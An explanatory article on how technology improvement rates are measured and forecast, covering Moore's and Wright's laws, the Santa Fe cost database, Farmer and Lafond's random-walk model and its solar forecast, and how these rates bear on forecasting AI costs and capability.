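# Yearly improvement rates across technologies, and where computing power, algorithms and AI capability fall among them

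## How the improvement of a technology is measured

A technology's improvement rate measures how fast its performance rises, or its cost falls, each year. Engineers have studied such rates since 1936, when the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published curves relating the cost of an airplane to the number built. The subject reached a wider public after 1965, when Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Researchers have since tracked many other technologies over decades. Most improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, but that percentage varies widely between technologies. Computing and communications usually improve by tens of percent a year, while most energy, transport and materials technologies improve by a few percent.

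The difference matters for forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose an AI system can do a job today, but at a hundred times the price a customer would pay. If AI gets cheaper the way computer chips did, with a dollar buying 39% more each year, the system becomes worth buying in 14 years. If AI improves more like batteries or engines, with a dollar buying only 5% more each year, that takes more than 90 years. If a dollar buys ten times as much each year, it takes two years.

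Choosing between these forecasts means choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the same kind of process generates every technology's cost history and that only the parameters differ. This assumption makes it possible to pool many short, noisy series from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database and estimate how large forecast errors usually are. It does not provide a rate for a technology without a long record of its own, so the forecaster still has to decide which other technologies it resembles.

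Exponential growth alone does not identify the right class of technologies either. Nagy and colleagues point out that beer production and offshore gas pipelines follow the same kind of curve as information technology, only more slowly. They were disputing a remark by Bill Gates, who called exponential improvement rare and complained that "we've all been spoiled and deeply confused by the IT model".

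### The improvement rate k

Write q(t) for the performance of a technology t years after some starting date, and q0 for its performance on that date. Steady exponential improvement then means

q(t) = q0 exp(kt).

If a technology's performance grows exponentially, its performance after t years is q(t) = q0e^(kt), where q0 is its starting performance. Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, call the constant k the technological improvement rate. Since ln q(t) = ln q0 + kt, plotting the natural logarithm of performance against the year gives a straight line with slope k.

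The same constant describes a falling cost. Let p(t) be the unit cost, meaning the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit of the technology, such as a watt of solar capacity or one transistor. Then

p(t) = p0 exp(−kt),

and cost halves in the time in which performance per dollar doubles. That doubling time is 0.693/k years, 0.693 being the natural logarithm of 2. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the sign inside the constant and write p0 exp(μt), with μ negative for a technology that improves. Their −μ is k.

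Researchers estimate k from a series of measurements in more than one way. Benson and Magee fit the straight line by regression, which uses every point. Farmer and Lafond average the year-to-year changes in the logarithm of cost, and this average depends only on the first and last observations because the values in between cancel. In their model, a shock such as a jump in material prices permanently shifts the level of cost, while in the regression it is a temporary departure from a fixed trend line. The two methods give nearly the same k on a long, clean series but can differ noticeably on a short, noisy one.

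In more familiar units, five values of k come out as follows.

| k (per year) | Performance per dollar after one year | Cost per unit after one year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | up 5% | down 5% | 14 years |
| 0.33 | up 39% | down 28% | 2.1 years |
| 0.40 | up 49% | down 33% | 21 months |
| 1.04 | 2.8 times as high | down 65% | 8 months |
| 2.30 | 10 times as high | down 90% | 3.6 months |

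Small differences in k compound quickly. Over ten years, performance grows by a factor of 1.6 at k = 0.05, 27 at k = 0.33, and about 33,000 at k = 1.04.

Published rates in "percent per year" can refer to two different quantities. Some are the actual growth over a year, exp(k) − 1, and others are k multiplied by a hundred. The two are nearly equal at k = 0.05 but differ greatly at high rates. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020), which estimates rates from patents, reports k. Its fastest technology, a branch of computer network management, has k = 2.288 and is listed as 228.8% per year. Read as actual growth, that figure would mean a 3.3-fold rise in performance in a year, whereas the formula gives a 9.9-fold rise.

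Confusing k with actual yearly growth can reverse a ranking, even at the rate chips improve. Farmer and Lafond describe a doubling every two years as "about 40%" a year, which is actual growth and corresponds to k = 0.35. Singh and colleagues give 36.5% for integrated circuits, which is k and corresponds to actual growth of 44%, so their rate is faster even though the figure they give is lower.

Cost figures can mislead in a similar way. A 90% fall in cost is equivalent to a 900% rise in performance per dollar. Because cost cannot fall by more than 100%, large differences between fast rates of improvement appear as small differences in percentage decline. Measured by k, a fall of 90% a year is more than twice as fast as one of 65%.

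### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law originally described the number of components per chip at which each component costs the least. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that putting more components on the same piece of semiconductor makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The lowest-cost number was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that it had been roughly doubling each year (k ≈ 0.69) and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975.

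Moore had drawn his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The projection held, however, and in 1975 he slowed the expected pace to a doubling every two years, or k = 0.35. The engineer Carver Mead gave the law its name. Farmer and Lafond explain that the 18-month doubling time often associated with the law, equivalent to k = 0.46, refers to computational speed, which is a different quantity.

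The generalized Moore's law extends Moore's law from chips to any technology. Under it, a technology's cost falls, or its performance rises, by a constant percentage each year, at a rate that differs between technologies. This is the formula for k above, stated as an empirical claim. Nagy and colleagues stress that the law can be read strongly, to mean that progress depends only on time and not on anything people control, such as research spending. Singh and colleagues read it more loosely, treating time as a proxy for advances in science, ideas borrowed from other fields, growing scale of production and anything else that accumulates over the years.

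Wright's law puts production in the place of time. In its usual modern form,

cost = B x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production (all the units made so far), B is the cost of the first unit, and w is a constant for the technology. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w). With w = 0.32 that factor is 0.80, so cost falls by 20% per doubling: if the hundredth airplane costs $1 million, the two-hundredth costs $800,000 and the four-hundredth $640,000. The aircraft industry knew this case well. RAND's *An Airframe Production Function*, a study of the reliability of such curves, uses the names "Eighty Per Cent Curve" and "Minus One-third Curve" for it, the second because an exponent of −1/3 gives almost the same factor, 0.79.

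The exponent varies by product. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* fitted the curve to Boeing's wartime production of the B-17 bomber and found w = 0.472, a 27.9% drop in labor hours per doubling of cumulative output. Mishina warns against attributing the whole drop to learning. Cumulative output and the monthly rate of output usually rise together, so it is hard to separate the effects of experience and economies of scale with a simple fit.

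*An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967) reports that Wright related cumulative production to the average labor cost of all the airplanes built so far, whereas most later users apply the formula to the cost of the latest unit. This choice barely affects the exponent. If the average cost of x airplanes is a·x^(−w), their total cost is a·x^(1−w), and for large x the next airplane costs close to (1−w)·a·x^(−w). The latest unit therefore costs a fixed fraction of the average, and both costs fall by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production.

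A larger difference, which Basnet and Magee (2016) emphasize in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, is that Wright studied a fixed design that a factory learned to make more cheaply, while Moore studied a succession of new designs. Later authors extended Wright's law to whole industries, using cumulative production as a rough proxy for effort of every kind. Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), who measured 28 technologies in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, object to this extension. They consider Moore's law the better description of long-run change across designs and would use Wright's law, also called the experience curve, mainly for a single design in a given factory.

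Moore's law predicts cost from the date alone, but Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production, so using Wright's law to forecast cost at a future date requires a forecast of production first. With w = 0.32, cost falls at k = 0.22 if cumulative production doubles every year, but at only k = 0.022 if it doubles every ten years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) finds Moore's law more convenient for business-as-usual forecasts and just as accurate. If production causes costs to fall, a government can use Wright's law, but not Moore's, to estimate what subsidizing early production would achieve.

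### Choosing what to measure

Each k describes one performance metric, the quantity a researcher tracks over time, and a single technology can have several metrics with different values of k. In his article, Moore expected the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component to rise from 50 in 1965 to about 1,000 in 1970, which implies k = 0.60. He expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth over the same period, which implies k = 0.46. A chip with 20 times as many components, each at a tenth of the cost, would cost twice as much, so the technology would have appeared to get worse if measured by cost per chip.

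The same problem affects statistics on computers. The National Academies' *Deconstructing the Computer* (2005) observes that the number of machines is a poor measure of the growth of computing, because most of the change is in what each machine can do.

Cost-based metrics measure how much a given sum of money buys. They apply to almost anything, which is why Nagy and colleagues chose unit cost for their comparison. They concede that the unit itself can change, since a transistor inside a modern chip does not perform like the separate transistor of earlier decades. The measured rate also depends on what is counted as the product. Farmer and Lafond note that solar modules have fallen in price faster than the rest of a solar installation, so the k of the module overstates the k of the electricity. Changes in a single input may also be a poor guide to the price of the whole product. In Mishina's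 figures, labor hours per B-17 fell by almost nine-tenths in the 35 months to August 1944, while the price the government paid fell by about 40% between the first and last bombers of the main production version.

Other metrics divide by weight, volume or energy. A designer of electric aircraft cares more about a battery's watt-hours per kilogram than its watt-hours per dollar, while the reverse is true for a power grid operator. Benson and Magee argue that a metric should reflect what decides a purchase, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. They apply this rule to a technology domain, which they define as the artifacts that fulfil one function using one body of knowledge. Optical fibers and some microscopes both rely on light reflecting inside a dense material, but they belong to different domains because they serve different functions. Within a domain, Singh and colleagues calculate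 the long-run rate only from record-breaking products. One firm's product line may level off while a rival's design continues the trend, so counting records across the whole domain avoids mistaking one firm's plateau for the end of progress.

Record performance regardless of cost, such as the speed of the world's fastest computer, depends on both performance per dollar and the number of dollars spent, and its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If computing per dollar improved at k = 0.33 while the budget for the largest machine doubled every year (k = 0.69), the record would grow at k = 1.02, nearly tripling each year, and about two-thirds of that rate would come from higher spending. Budgets cannot double forever, so a forecaster who projects the record as though it were a cost trend will overshoot once spending growth slows.

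### The quantities measured for AI

Several measures of AI fit this scheme. *Compute price-performance* is the number of computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. *Training efficiency* is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and its growth is often called algorithmic progress. The *fixed-performance price* is the price of running the cheapest AI model that reaches a given score on a standard test, or benchmark. The *task horizon* is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a human would need to do it. *Physical inputs* are the electricity, buildings and equipment that AI data centers need, measured by their cost per unit, such as dollars per kilowatt-hour.

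The price-performance of computing, the fixed-performance price and the cost of physical inputs are all based on cost, so a forecaster can compare them with the unit cost of solar modules or transistors without much adjustment. Training efficiency is measured per unit of computation instead of per unit of money, so it is closer to the fuel economy of an engine. When researchers track the task horizon across the most capable systems of each year, they record the best performance achieved at any cost, and part of its growth may come from larger budgets. Raw benchmark scores have no lasting improvement rate k, because they cannot exceed 100% and so cannot keep growing by a constant percentage.

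## The Santa Fe Performance Curve Database

To compare improvement rates across industries, researchers need yearly cost records for many unrelated technologies. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer and others built the Performance Curve Database at the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico, to provide these records. In 2013 it was the largest collection of its kind, and the best-known tests of technology forecasting use its data.

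### What the database holds

Nagy and colleagues searched research articles, government reports and market research for any technology with usable data. They accepted a series if its unit kept the same function throughout and it gave both production and price (or cost) for at least ten years without a gap. Otherwise, the selection depended on what data were available. Sixty-two technologies qualified, with records of 10 to 39 years.

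Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the same database. When two series covered the same technology, they kept the longer or better one. They also added a few series from other sources, including the cost of sequencing a human genome. Their 66 series range in length from 8 annual values (sorbitol, a sweetener) to 79 (American milk). Chemicals and metals account for 43 of them and energy for 10. Electronic hardware, consumer goods and food have four each, and genome sequencing is the only series from genomics.

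Nagy and colleagues expected the biases to be random and largely cancel across many independent datasets. That is reasonable for measurement errors but less so for the selection of technologies, because people keep long records mainly of products that succeed. A technology that failed after five years could not have met the ten-year rule, and Nagy and colleagues note that annual production in the database rarely falls by much. A forecaster who applies these rates to a young technology therefore assumes that it will survive.

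The chemical data come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, and they stop at about that date. Nearly two-thirds of the series therefore cover a period when oil was cheap, before the price shocks of the 1970s raised the cost of the chemical industry's raw materials. No series in the collection goes past 2013.

The data also don't adjust for product quality. A television counts as one television however much its picture improves, so the measured rate understates progress. Electricity has a stable unit, the kilowatt-hour, but making coal and nuclear power cleaner and safer has raised their cost, which appears in the data as a lack of progress. Some series track prices and others track production costs, and the two can diverge for years when profit margins change. Farmer and Lafond would have liked to correct for all this but found it too much work, and dropping every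 questionable series would have left them with little data.

The units need checking before anyone quotes a rate. Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies* lists the unit of each of the 66 series, and a few are not in money. The milk series counts cows per million pounds of milk, and the corn series counts acres per thousand bushels. The series for American cars is in gallons per mile. At its measured rate, fuel use per mile would have fallen by almost four-fifths in 20 years, which is hard to believe of ordinary cars, so the unit or the data may be wrong. The series called "nuclear electricity" is in dollars per watt, a unit for the cost of building a plant.

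The institute's website was still supplying files on December 12, 2023, when Our World in Data downloaded a solar series from it (*Solar photovoltaic module price*, 2026). All 66 series are also available in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023). The database has no direct successor for costs. Some of the same researchers have since built a collection of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, but Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, use it to study how widely people adopt a technology rather than how much its cost falls.

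### Fast and slow technologies

Farmer and Lafond estimated k for each series and tested whether the improvement was distinguishable from zero at the 10% significance level. Fifty-three series passed. The table shows a selection of the series, including two that failed the test. The last column gives the volatility (capital K), which is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost.

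| Technology | Annual values | k (per year) | Cost change per year | Volatility K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 0.84 | −57% | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.58 | −44% | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.50 | −39% | 0.24 |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 37 | 0.45 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Laser diodes | 13 | 0.36 | −30% | 0.29 |
| Polyester fiber | 13 | 0.12 | −11% | 0.10 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 0.10 | −10% | 0.15 |
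| US cars (fuel per mile) | 21 | 0.08 | −8% | 0.05 |
| Concentrating solar power | 26 | 0.07 | −7% | 0.07 |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | 0.04 | −4% | 0.05 |
| Milk (US) | 79 | 0.02 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Crude oil (failed the test) | 23 | −0.01 | +1% | 0.07 |
| Nuclear plants (failed the test) | 20 | −0.13 | +14% | 0.22 |

Of the 53 improving series, 48 have a k of 0.12 or less, with a median of about 0.07. The other five, which are the four kinds of electronic hardware and DNA sequencing, have a k of 0.36 or more. Solar modules have a k about a fifth of the transistor's, which puts them in the lower group with plastics and synthetic fibers, although they are often said to follow a path like that of computer chips.

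The gap might be narrower in a broader sample, since five series are few and the people who collected the data did not try to cover every industry evenly. A handful of additional technologies with k near 0.2 would fill it. Still, a forecaster choosing a reference class from this collection will find two widely separated groups, and almost none of the 53 rates are close to the overall average.

Farmer and Lafond had a good reason to leave out the 13 series that failed the test, since they wanted to study how improving technologies improve. But the omission makes technological progress look more typical than it was. Six of the 13 are energy series: nuclear plants, crude oil, gasoline, gas pipelines, gas-fired power plants and Brazilian ethanol. The four remaining energy series have an average k of about 0.065, compared with roughly 0.02 for all ten. The effect is smaller across the whole collection,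 where including the 13 lowers the median from about 0.07 to 0.06.

Fuel prices partly explain how costs have changed across energy technologies. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890, and Farmer and Lafond report that more than a hundred minerals have each changed in price by less than a factor of ten over a century. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, so if its price stays flat, that 40% would remain even if power plants were free. Doubling the plants' efficiency, from one-third to two-thirds of the theoretical limit, would halve the fuel cost once, whereas the cost of solar modules halves about every seven years.

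Dependence on scarce resources also makes trends less regular. In an earlier review, *Dynamics of technological development in the energy sector*, Farmer and Trancik found steadier trends in wind and solar power than in natural gas or nuclear fission. Their reasons include reliance on scarce resources and pressures on a technology other than cost.

The rate also depends on the years a series covers. Solar modules cost $256 a watt in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and $0.82 in 2013. The real price fell by a factor of about 2,330 in 57 years, which gives k = 0.14. Since 1980 the rate has been 0.10.

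### A random walk with drift

A measured k describes the past. To turn it into a forecast with honest error bars, Farmer and Lafond needed a model simple enough to test on short series. They work with y, the natural logarithm of cost. Each year y falls by k and also moves up or down by a random amount n:

y(t) = y(t−1) − k + n(t).

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The drift is the steady fall of k per year. The shocks n come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K.

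In this model shocks accumulate, because each year starts from wherever the previous year ended. If a product becomes 20% more expensive this year, next year's fall begins from the higher price. After τ years,

y(t+τ) = y(t) − kτ + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ).

Good and bad years partly cancel out, so the variance of the summed shocks is K²τ and their typical size grows only with the square root of time. Even a forecaster who knew k exactly would face this error.

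In practice the forecaster must estimate k, and does so by averaging the last m yearly changes. The variance of that average is K²/m. Applying a slightly wrong slope for τ years multiplies the mistake by τ and its variance by τ². If both sources of error are added together,

expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

When the slope is estimated from ten yearly changes (m = 10), half of the expected squared error in a ten-year forecast comes from future shocks and half from error in that estimate. In a thirty-year forecast, the slope error accounts for three-quarters. A short record therefore harms distant forecasts much more than near ones.

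The forecaster must also estimate K. Doing so from the same m changes multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m−1)/(m−3). This factor is 1.07 for the 33 changes in the solar series, 2 for five changes and 3 for four. With three changes (four annual prices) or fewer, the expected squared error is not finite, even though k can still be calculated from four prices.

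One more correction proved necessary. In the data, a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another, and the same is true of slow years. Part of the cause may be bookkeeping: most figures are averages over a year, so a price rise in December appears mainly in the next year's average. Farmer and Lafond let each year's shock carry over into the next by writing n(t) = v(t) + θv(t−1), where the v are independent and θ measures how much carries over. The expected squared error, before the adjustment for estimating K, becomes

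K² [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)] / (1 + θ²),

which reduces to the simpler formula when θ = 0.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it makes the model's predicted errors match the actual forecast errors. With θ = 0, the model predicts squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. The choice of θ is less secure than the rest of the model. Estimating θ separately for each technology and averaging gives only about 0.25, and they think the true value probably differs between technologies. Their data series are too short to settle the matter, so 0.63 is partly a calibration that compensates for whatever else the model leaves out.

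### Faster technologies are harder to forecast

The table above shows volatility rising with speed. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 technologies:

K = 0.02 + 0.76k,

with an R² of 0.87, meaning that the line accounts for 87% of the variation in K. They knew of no prior reason to expect this. They suggest that investors in technology may trade risk against return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

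Combining this line with the error formula gives a forecast for a typical technology improving at any given rate. For a forecast ten years ahead based on ten yearly changes (m = τ = 10), with θ = 0.63, the expected squared error is 35.3K², and its square root is 5.94K. The comparison below applies this to a technology improving as fast as computing and one improving as fast as wind or geothermal power.

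| | k = 0.05 | k = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility K from the line | 0.058 | 0.324 |
| Standard deviation of the log forecast | 0.34 | 1.93 |
| Median gain in performance per dollar | 1.65 times | 55 times |
| One-standard-deviation range | 1.2 to 2.3 times | 8 to 375 times |
| Chance of no gain at all | 7% | 2% |

About two-thirds of outcomes should fall inside the one-standard-deviation range. For the slow technology, the top of that range is twice the bottom, and a planner could accept either end. For the fast one, the top is almost 50 times the bottom. Its range runs from an eightfold gain in ten years, which corresponds to a steady k of 0.21, to a 375-fold gain, which corresponds to 0.59. Ten years of data on a fast technology therefore leave its next ten years very uncertain. The direction of change is still more certain for the fast technology, because its volatility is smaller relative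 to its drift.

Five fast technologies largely determine the line behind these ranges, and those five are inconsistent with one another. The line gives a volatility of 0.40 for transistors and 0.66 for DNA sequencing, but the measured values are 0.24 and 0.83. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a curve in which K rises as k to the power 0.72. This curve gives a volatility of 0.26 at k = 0.40 and narrows the range to between 12 and 260 times. Either way, a forecast for a fast technology should use that technology's own volatility if its record is long enough.

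### Testing the model on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. For each technology, they chose a past year, estimated k and K from the five most recent yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year of the record, up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this from each following year, which produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the recorded costs. Five changes are very few to base a real forecast on, but a short window leaves more years for scoring.

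The errors grew with the forecast horizon, as the formula predicts. Once Farmer and Lafond divided each error by its expected size, errors from different technologies and horizons followed nearly the same bell-shaped distribution (Student's t, which has fatter tails than the normal because K is an estimate). This supports their central assumption that technologies differ in their rates and volatilities but otherwise follow the same random process. When they repeated the test 10,000 times, each time deleting a random half of the technologies, the errors grew in a similar pattern.

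Forecasts improved as Farmer and Lafond raised the window from 4 yearly changes to 16, and the errors shrank roughly as expected if each technology's rate k stays constant. If rates often shifted, short windows would have given better forecasts because they leave out outdated data. The whole record is therefore normally a better basis for a forecast than the last few years, even when recent progress looks faster.

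Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts show no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, but beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast. They caution that few series are long enough to test distant forecasts. Testing a 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes requires at least 26 annual values, and only nine of the 53 technologies they list have that many. Of those nine, only transistors and DRAM improved quickly, so the evidence that one can forecast rapid improvement two decades ahead comes from two closely related products of the same industry.

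Long series also have more weight in the pooled result because they allow many more combinations of starting year and horizon. American milk alone accounts for about 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond checked that weighting every technology equally does not change the results qualitatively.

Expert opinion, the usual alternative, has done poorly in at least one important case. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. They recommend using statistical and expert forecasts side by side, and they regard their own method as a benchmark that others should be able to beat by adding data on production, research spending or patents. Lafond and colleagues tried adding production data, and the next section compares the two methods.

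### The solar forecast of 2013 and its outcome

Farmer and Lafond applied their model to solar modules, starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt. Using an improvement rate of k = 0.10, a volatility of K = 0.15 and 33 past price changes, they expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The volatility is high for such a moderate improvement rate because module prices had strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s.

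They also worked out when solar would become cheaper than a rival. Suppose the rival starts at a third of solar's price and, like coal, does not get cheaper on average. At k = 0.10, solar closes a threefold gap in 11 years, so each has even odds of being cheaper in 2024, and solar is more likely to be cheaper after that. If the rival's price is more volatile, the odds stay closer to even before and after 2024, but the date at which they are even does not change.

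For 2025, their formula gives a median module price of about 25 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a one-standard-deviation range of 11 to 56 cents. Actual prices fell faster than the median path. The global average module price has dropped 75% since 2017, according to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*. If that drop took until 2025, it corresponds to k = 0.17, while the forecast rate would have cut prices by 55% over the same eight years.

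If the module price had stayed at 82 cents from 2013 to 2017, the 75% fall after 2017 would have brought it to about 21 cents, already below the forecast's median. Prices also fell between 2013 and 2017, so the true figure is lower. To fall below the forecast's 95% range, a module would have to cost less than about 5 cents in 2013 dollars. That would have required another 75% fall between 2013 and 2017, and prices did not fall that steeply. The price is therefore below the median forecast but within the 95% range, though a single technology cannot confirm that the range has the right width.

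Some of the recent fall in module prices comes from shrinking profit margins, not lower production costs. REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025) attributes record-low module prices to oversupply. A press release from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), reproduced in North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*, describes thin margins and prices close to production cost after China's factories expanded. Firms cannot sell below cost indefinitely, so shrinking margins can lower prices only so far. IRENA expects upward pressure on the total cost of installations in 2026, after which it expects costs to fall "far more slowly than before" to 2035.

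Solar module prices were roughly stable from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, after falling steeply since 2022, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, a report on IRENA's figures. The average cost of solar electricity over a plant's lifetime rose from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025, even though the cost of building a solar plant fell by 6%.

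In an earlier forecast, based on data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, with expected-error ranges of 3 to 12 cents and 0.4 to 11 cents. They estimated that electricity from large plants would cost about two-thirds as much. Interpolating gives a central figure of about 2.3 cents for large plants in 2025, while IRENA's figure for the actual cost is 4.4 cents. Inflation since 2009 explains part of the difference, and the actual cost is well within the expected error. Solar electricity therefore cost more than forecast even though modules cost less, partly because land, labor and financing do not improve as fast as modules.

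### Trends that stopped

The random-walk model allows for bad years but keeps k constant, so a halt lasting decades would be an unlikely run of bad luck. Yet such halts are common in the 11 long series collected in *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. The group counted 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years.

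Some of the plateaus lasted decades. The record for the longest bridge span stood for 45 years after 1937, the height record for structures for 46 years after 1963, and the altitude record for crewed flight for more than half a century after 1970. The land speed record had three plateaus, of 12, 24 and 27 years. The fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and was still flat when the data ended in 1970.

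These cases differ from the Santa Fe data in ways that make plateaus more likely to appear. Eight of the 11 series track records achieved at any cost, and a record stays flat whenever nobody pays to break it. There is much less demand for a faster car on a salt flat than for cheaper computer memory. AI Impacts also identified the plateaus by eye and took many of the series from its own earlier search for sudden jumps, which tend to have periods of little progress before and after them.

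The Santa Fe data could hardly reveal such plateaus. Many of the series are only 15 or 20 years long, too short to contain two decades of progress followed by two decades of standstill. A technology that stood still for its whole record would also have failed Farmer and Lafond's test for improvement and been excluded. Their finding that rates are stable therefore holds best over the 10 or 15 years that most of the series allow them to test, and the slower progress they found beyond 11 years may be an early sign of the same stalls.

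AI Impacts suggests several causes, including physical limits, regulation and shifts of research effort during the Second World War. Cheaper fuel can also remove the reason to save it, as may have happened with tractors. The technology scholar Devendra Sahal offers another explanation, which is that engineers refine one basic design until they have its best version, and progress resumes only when a new design replaces it.

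A technology that improves quickly can still stall. Lasers raised the greatest intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in the 16 years to 1976. That is a k of about 1.4, faster than any technology in the Santa Fe data. The record then did not rise for 19 years. If Farmer and Lafond's line is extended to so high a rate, their model would have given a pause that long a probability of well under 1%.

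## Moore's law against Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model forecasts a technology's cost from its past costs alone. If Wright's law is right, adding how many units the industry has made and will make should improve the forecast. The choice of law also changes what a measured k means. Under Wright's law, production drives costs down, so k rises when demand surges and falls when the market matures, whereas under Moore's law costs fall with time regardless of production, so k stays the same.

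### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas from the literature on their 62 technologies. In each formula, the logarithm of cost depends linearly on one or two variables. Here t is the date, q is production in the current year, and x is cumulative production including the current year.

| Formula | Variables | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | t | Cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production |
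| Wright | log x | Cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | log (x − q) | As in Wright, but the current year's production does not count yet |
| Goddard | log q | Only economies of scale matter, so cost depends on this year's output |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log q, log (x − q) | Scale and past experience both matter |
| Nordhaus | t, log x | Time and experience both matter |

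They compared the formulas by hindcasting, fitting each one by least squares to all the data before the starting year. The five formulas they kept produced 37,745 prediction errors, or about 7,500 per formula.

They measured each error as the logarithm (to base 10) of the actual cost divided by the predicted cost. An error of 0.3 in either direction means that the prediction was off by a factor of two. The square root of the size of this error grew roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead, τ:

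root error = α + βτ.

Both α and β depend partly on the formula and partly on the technology. Across the five formulas, α ranged from 0.16 to 0.19 and β from 0.024 to 0.028, so the root error grew by about 0.025 with each additional year of forecast horizon. With α = 0.17 and β = 0.025, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew slightly faster under Moore's law, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Goddard's formula did significantly worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production contains information that current output does not. The gap was small, though, so economies of scale probably account for much of what the other formulas predict.

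Wright's law predicted costs slightly better than Moore's law, but this result overstates how useful it is for forecasting the cost in a particular year. The test used the level of production that each industry actually reached, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well, but its errors on later data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The cause is overfitting. When cumulative production grows steadily, its logarithm rises almost linearly with time, so the regression can divide the trend between the two variables in almost any proportion. The fit may even produce two large coefficients of opposite sign, whose effects cancel in the past data but not in the future. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula also has an extra coefficient, and it did worse than most at long horizons. Adding variables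 can reduce accuracy in other forecasting tasks too. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) describes an attempt to predict in which years the frontier of a technological capability would advance. Adding twenty indicators about products to four based on the frontier's own history lowered accuracy in most of the 19 test years.

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Ten years ahead, the typical error is a factor of 1.5 for the formula with the lowest β and 1.6 for the one with the highest. For technologies, the corresponding factors are 1.1 and 2.1. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminum were among the easiest to forecast. Finding the right reference class therefore matters far more to a forecaster than choosing between Moore's law and Wright's law.

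### Sahal's identity

Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws should be so hard to tell apart. Suppose that cost falls exponentially, p = p0 exp(−kt), and that cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, so that x = A exp(gt). The second equation gives the date as a function of production, t = (1/g) ln(x/A). Substituting this into the first gives

p = p0 (x/A)^(−k/g).

This is Wright's law, p = B x^(−w), with B = p0 A^(k/g) and

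w = k/g.

While both trends hold, cost will follow a Wright curve when plotted against cumulative production and a Moore curve when plotted against time, whether production causes all of the decline or none of it.

Solar modules fit the identity closely. Over 41 years of data, Lafond and colleagues measured k = 0.121 and g = 0.318, which implies w = 0.38. They also estimated w directly from cost and production, and got 0.380. Cumulative production doubled every 2.2 years, and the cost fell by 23% in that time, which matches the drop per doubling implied by a Wright exponent of 0.38.

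They made the same measurements for 50 other technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe database. The table shows six of the 51.

| Technology | k | g | k/g | w, estimated directly | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.498 | 0.582 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 44% |
| DRAM | 0.446 | 0.634 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 38% |
| Laser diodes | 0.293 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 17% |
| Solar modules | 0.121 | 0.318 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |
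| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 0.038 | 0.357 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
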